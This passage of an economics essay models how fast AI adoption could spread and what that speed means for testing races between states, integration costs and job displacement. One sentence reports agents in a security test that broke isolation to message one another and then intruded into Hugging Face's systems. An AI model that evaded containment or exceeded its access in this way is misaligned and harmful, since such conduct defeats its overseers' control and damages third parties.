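| State skips tests | +1 | −2 |

Each state does better by skipping tests, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2 when they could have had 0 by testing. But if the rival can copy a new system quickly and the lead is worth only 1 point, testing is always better. Fast copying therefore reduces both dangers, as long as governments recognize how short their lead would be.

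Hegseth's memo suggests that the American government sees the lead as very valuable. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. It lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. A new team can waive any such requirement not set by law, as Air University also reported. In September, the department's top AI officer dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

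In practice, the department has been more cautious. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT arrived after months of security testing. The version on GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Security testing mainly checks whether a system protects its data, so a secure model can still give bad advice. Hegseth told staff to "distrust and verify" whatever the AI produces, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. The military reportedly made heavy use of other AI tools in this year's war with Iran. Michael says that people still choose the targets without AI, but that AI can suggest when to strike them.

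Russia and Ukraine have both sent unfinished drones into battle. Meduza reports that Russian commanders accepted clearly unfinished models and improved them at the front, which put Russia ahead in several areas. The risk was often reasonable, because a failed drone costs little and its pilot sees the failure at once. An error in software for planning campaigns, however, could go unnoticed until a war starts, when there would be little time to fix it.

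## How fast a catch-up could run: models with numbers

A catch-up in AI use could take from about two years to more than twenty, depending mainly on how fast the full cost of adopting AI falls. The price of AI itself is falling fast enough that, if nothing else mattered, adoption could go from 10% to 90% of its final level in about two years. Integration costs probably fall more slowly. If they fall by 30% to 50% a year, a simple model predicts that the same rise would take 7 to 14 years. Nobody has measured that rate, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

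### Firms with different thresholds

Suppose each firm has a threshold, the most it would pay to have AI take over a certain kind of work, and adopts AI as soon as the total cost drops below it. Thresholds differ between firms because, for example, a firm with thousands of clerks has more to save than a firm with ten. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of firms that have adopted by year t is

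A(t) = Φ((gt − m) / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost, s is the spread of the log thresholds, and m sets the starting point. The result is an S-curve very close to the logistic one. Φ reaches 10% when the expression in brackets is −1.28 and 90% when it is 1.28, so

10–90 time = 2.56 s / g

The initial cost affects when the catch-up starts but not how long it takes.

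The value of s is a guess. With s = 2, a firm at the 90th percentile would pay about 170 times as much as one at the 10th, roughly the ratio of 5,000 workers to 30. The cost therefore has to fall about 170-fold for adoption to rise from 10% to 90%. The table shows how many years that rise takes under different assumptions.

| Yearly fall in total cost | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 23 | 34 |
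| 30% | 7 | 14 | 22 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 7.4 | 11 |
| Tenfold | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 13-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Firms in the same industry are more alike than firms in general, so s should be smaller within an industry. A single industry could therefore adopt AI within a few years while the whole economy took much longer.

### How fast AI prices are falling

The 13-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

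Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They drop at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. At the slower rate, adoption in the threshold model with s = 2 takes 3.3 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 25-fold on another, which would imply 10–90 times of 4.4 and 1.6 years. All of these are fast compared with past cases of adoption.

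But the cost of getting work done may fall more slowly than prices on benchmarks. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries, automatic checks and a person who approves the result, and expected the cost of all this to fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the price fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss, since investors might not pay for that indefinitely. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

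Electricity is another reason for caution. According to Roodman and Bye, AI prices have fallen 54 times as fast as electricity prices did in the century up to 1973, which implies that electricity prices fell about 5% a year. With s = 2, that rate would imply a 10–90 time of about a century, but electric motors took only 27 years to spread through American factories. Motors gave factory owners a better layout as well as power, so the price of electricity was a poor guide to how fast they would adopt them.

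Better AI can also speed up adoption by making AI worth more to each firm, even if costs don't fall. If every threshold rises by v a year on the same logarithmic scale, the 10–90 time becomes 2.56 s / (g + v). If the total cost halves every year and AI's value to firms grows by 20% a year, the 10–90 time is about 6 years, compared with 7.4 years from falling costs alone.

### When integration dominates the cost

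Suppose a firm would have to spend $100,000 a year on AI and another $100,000 a year, spread over the life of the system, on integration. If AI prices fall 13-fold a year and integration costs fall by 30% a year, then after two years the AI costs about $600 and the integration $49,000. Integration is then 99% of the total, so further falls in the price of AI barely reduce it. After that, the speed of adoption depends mainly on how fast integration costs fall. With s = 2, adoption takes about 14 years to go from 10% to 90% if those costs fall by 30% a year, 7 years if they halve each year, and 2 years if they fall tenfold each year.

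A catch-up can also start fast and then slow down. Suppose AI makes up 90% of the total cost when adoption is at 10%, and the same two rates apply. As the price of AI falls steeply, adoption rises to 38% after one year and 57% after two, but it takes about six more years to reach 90%. The first two years would look like the start of a sudden, economy-wide transformation.

Nomura and Tatsumi (2026) explain in *AI Deployment and Productivity* that integration is expensive because firms have to connect AI to a patchwork of old systems, meet rules on security and data, and redesign how they approve work, handle exceptions and monitor results. This takes a lot of skilled labor, including engineers whom AI suppliers send to work inside the customer's company. Nomura and Tatsumi expect costs to decline gradually as firms record and reuse what they learn, but think costs may rise quickly while a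 firm is expanding its use of AI. They give no rates for either change. Tatsumi works for Accenture, which sells this kind of help, so he knows the work well but also has a commercial interest in it.

The cost of integration could fall much faster if AI agents did most of it. The cost of the technical work should then fall with the price of AI, but people would still have to decide questions of access and liability.

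Even a small amount of human work can limit adoption in this model. Suppose agents can do 80% of the integration for almost nothing, while the cost of the other 20% stays the same. The total cost can then fall at most fivefold, which is Amdahl's law again. Starting from 10%, adoption stalls at about 32% because the cost is still above most firms' thresholds. If people are needed for only 1% of the cost, adoption can reach about 85%. A catch-up of about two years therefore requires either agents that do nearly all of their own integration, including winning the trust of managers and lawyers, or AI that needs very little integration.

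### What the speeds would mean for jobs

Suppose AI eventually takes over work equal to 16 million jobs, roughly a tenth of American employment. If displacement follows a logistic curve, its yearly peak is about 1.1 × 16 million jobs divided by the number of years it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of that total.

| 10–90 time | Peak displacement | Compared with current layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.9 million jobs a year | 5% |
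| 14 years | 1.3 million | 7% |
| 7 years | 2.5 million | 13% |
| 2 years | 8.8 million | 47% |

The last column uses official figures for October 2026, when American employers laid off 1.567 million people (Carter 2026, *Job Market*), an annual rate of about 18.8 million. Comparing displacement with layoffs makes it look milder than it would be, because in ordinary times employers hire about as many people as leave. Net job growth is a stricter comparison. Over 20 years, displacement would peak at about 73,000 jobs a month, while employers had been adding only about 50,000 a month before November. Over two years, it would peak at more than 700,000 a month.

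AI could do work equal to 16 million jobs by replacing 16 million people or by taking over a tenth of every American worker's tasks. In the second case, nobody would have to lose their job, although employers might hire fewer people. Demand for work can also rise when AI makes it cheaper. Irwin reports that job openings in October were the highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services (Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Employers in those fields evidently still want people, even though AI can do many of the tasks.

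### Mixed firms and all-AI firms

Whether workers lose their jobs when AI takes over tasks depends partly on whether people and AI work in the same firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) modeled this at Google DeepMind in *Organizing Intelligence*. In their model, people lose work gradually when AI replaces them inside mixed firms, but suddenly when all-AI firms outcompete human ones.

In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A coder or writer working alone has a combined score of only 1.8 because the weaker skill holds them back, but a team with equal numbers of both scores 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks is therefore better than any of these people alone but worse than a balanced team.

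The size of the team matters too. Output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

where L is the combined skill score, m is the number of workers and y is how well they coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work. When y is below 1, the last term shrinks as the team grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information in handoffs. Coders and writers have a y of 0.75, which makes six the best team size. Better coordination raises the best size, and when y exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

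Imas and colleagues then model two ways AI could improve. In both, a copy of the AI costs as much as the lowest wage a person would accept.

In one case, the AI's skills are fixed at 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80. At first, an all-AI firm of the best size produces about 12.2 per copy, compared with 13.8 per person in a balanced human team, and all twelve coders and writers have jobs. When coordination reaches about 0.85, the AI firms' output per copy has risen 13% and matches the human team's output per person. Slightly above that level, the AI firms can undercut every human team, and employment drops from twelve to zero.

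In the other case, AI and people already work together, and the AI coordinates almost as well as the best human managers. As the AI's skill rises from 3 to 3.3, the number of coders and writers in the mixed firm falls continuously from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). The decline has no jump, but a 10% improvement in skill still eliminates all of these jobs.

The general condition depends on the most output per worker that a firm can get with a given mix of people and AI. If a mixed firm does better than the average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm, people and AI work together and employment changes continuously. This tends to happen when their skills complement each other. If mixing makes a firm worse than that average, people and AI work in separate firms. Human firms then keep all their workers as long as

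(output per copy in an all-AI firm) / (cost of a copy) < (output per person in a human firm) / (lowest acceptable wage)

Once AI improves enough to reverse the inequality, the human firms close. Mixing people and AI tends to make a firm worse when AI is both more skilled and better at coordinating, because each added person lowers the firm's skill and coordination. An economy can also move from one pattern to the other as AI improves, with unemployment rising gradually and then jumping.

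Imas and colleagues collect evidence that AI agents still coordinate poorly. In studies from 2025, systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. In September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. Agents can also get better at coordinating in ways that a business could not rely on. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a security test, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

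The model describes employment at each level of AI ability but doesn't include time. A jump in the model could take years in practice, because new firms have to win customers and obtain computing power, and industries would probably reach their tipping points at different times. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and that regulation, competition between AI suppliers and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one giant firm from taking over a market.

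All-AI firms avoid most of the integration work that slows established firms. They have no old software to connect and no staff to retrain, much as new cotton mills in North Carolina had no line shafts to replace. If such firms become competitive, AI use could rise quickly even if established firms never finish integrating it.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht also expects two phases. At first, AI resembles earlier automation, and people move to the tasks it cannot do. All-AI firms come later, perhaps by about five years, because agents must first become more autonomous and more general. Leicht warns that stable employment in the first phase would make the optimists seem right just as more serious displacement approached.

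Falling wages might give some warning of job losses. In a model by Imas and colleagues, introducing an AI about as capable as the average person cuts specialists' pay by 30%, but everyone keeps their job. Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before employment. Findings from American studies so far differ on which has moved first.

### How speed itself can do harm

In the model of Imas and colleagues, workers who lose their jobs stop earning a wage from these firms. Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026) examines what happens to such workers next. In his model, AI eventually replaces 35% of the workforce, however fast the transition. A faster transition still does lasting harm, because people who cannot find new work soon enough give up looking for good.

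Displaced workers enter a queue for retraining. About a fifth of those in the queue move into new work each year, and others leave the labor force for good. They are more likely to leave when people join the queue faster than others find work, and when pay in the remaining jobs falls. On a logistic curve with steepness b, the peak inflow is

0.35 × b / 4

of the workforce per year. Levy Yeyati compares a slow and a fast transition:

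| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness b | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 10–90 time | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Final labor force participation, compared with 100% at the start | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Share of displaced workers who give up for good | 19% | 42% |
| Final wage in the remaining jobs, compared with the start | 80% | 85% |

Wages in the remaining jobs end up higher after the fast transition because fewer people compete for those jobs. Someone who looked only at wages could therefore conclude that the faster transition went better.

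A firm that replaces its clerks makes it harder for clerks everywhere to find work, but it does not bear that harm, so no single firm has a reason to slow down. The deficient-demand model adds a similar side effect, because dismissed workers also buy less from other firms. Levy Yeyati calculates that the best speed for society corresponds to a 10–90 time of about 12 years, compared with about 5 years at his illustrative market speed.

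That comparison is weaker than it looks. The best speed depends on how much worse permanent exit is than unemployment, and Levy Yeyati assumes it is five times as bad. The market speed is also faster than surveys of AI adoption suggest. He reports that they imply a steepness of 0.3 to 0.6, or 7 to 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. His best speed falls inside that range, so actual adoption might be faster or slower than the best speed. The surveys also provide little information about depth of use, which matters more for jobs. The model leaves out most ways AI could create demand for workers, although in an extension, new kinds of work make fast adoption less harmful.

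The model also assumes that the number of people who retrain and find new work grows in proportion to the number waiting, but real colleges and training programs have a limited number of places. If they could retrain 1.5% of the workforce a year, they could keep up with the slow transition even at its peak. The fast transition displaces 35% of workers, and retraining them all would take more than 20 years. Many would not wait that long. The case against a fast transition may therefore be stronger than Levy Yeyati's equations imply.

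In his account, a country that can move people into new work quickly can also handle faster AI adoption, so he recommends building up retraining before displacement peaks. A two-year catch-up would leave almost no time to do that once it had started.

### Waiting for a better model

A firm can have good reasons to delay adoption even when AI would already pay for itself. One is that it expects the technology to improve, as farmers did with early tractors. Unlike those farmers, AI users rent the technology and can usually switch to a cheaper model when one appears. But they cannot recover what they spend on integration, so they have reason to wait if they expect integration to become cheaper.

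Suppose AI would save a firm B dollars a year indefinitely, integration is a single payment that falls at rate g, and r is the interest rate. The firm does best by adopting when the integration cost reaches

B / (r + g)

A firm should adopt AI when the saving it would lose by waiting a little longer equals what it would gain from cheaper integration and delayed payment. If AI would save $300,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%, adoption is profitable once integration costs less than $3 million. But if that cost halves every year, the firm should wait three more years, until it falls to about $380,000.

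When every firm expects the cost of AI to fall at the same steady rate, waiting delays the whole catch-up but does not change how long it lasts once it starts. The cost at which each firm is willing to adopt drops by the same proportion, so the S-curve of adoption shifts to the right and keeps its shape. Unused capability accumulates in the meantime, even though every firm is behaving sensibly.

A slowdown in AI progress could then release some of this delayed adoption at once. If firms suddenly learned that integration costs would fall by only 10% a year instead of halving, the firm in the example would be willing to pay almost $1.5 million, nearly four times as much as before. With s = 2, enough firms would be above their new thresholds to raise adoption from 30% to about 56%, limited only by how fast they could install the systems. This assumes that firms would believe the news and would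 not also lower their estimates of what AI was worth.

### Copying rivals

Competition has the opposite effect on timing. A firm whose rivals all use AI may lose customers if it does not, and it can also learn from their experience. In the threshold model, suppose the logarithm of each firm's threshold rises by k as adoption goes from none to all. The 10–90 time shortens to

(2.56 s − 0.8 k) / g

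because firms' thresholds rise by 0.8k while adoption goes from 10% to 90%, so the cost has less far to fall.

With s = 2 and costs that halve every year, adoption takes 7.4 years without imitation. It takes 6.1 years if firms would pay three times as much once all their rivals had adopted, and 4.7 years if they would pay ten times as much. Imitation of this strength speeds up the catch-up considerably but doesn't make it a jump. Adoption jumps only if each new group of adopters persuades an even larger group to follow, which happens when k is more than about 2.5 times s. With s = 2, firms would have to be willing to pay at least 150 times as much once all their rivals had adopted, which is hard to imagine across a whole economy.

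A jump is much easier among similar firms. If s is 0.5, as it might be for competing law firms or insurers of about the same size, a 3.5-fold rise in what they would pay is enough to cause one. Competitive panic is therefore more likely to transform one industry at a time than all of them together. Imitation can also slow adoption at the start, because a firm that expects to learn from its rivals' mistakes has a reason to wait. This may partly explain why so few companies followed Block in cutting jobs.
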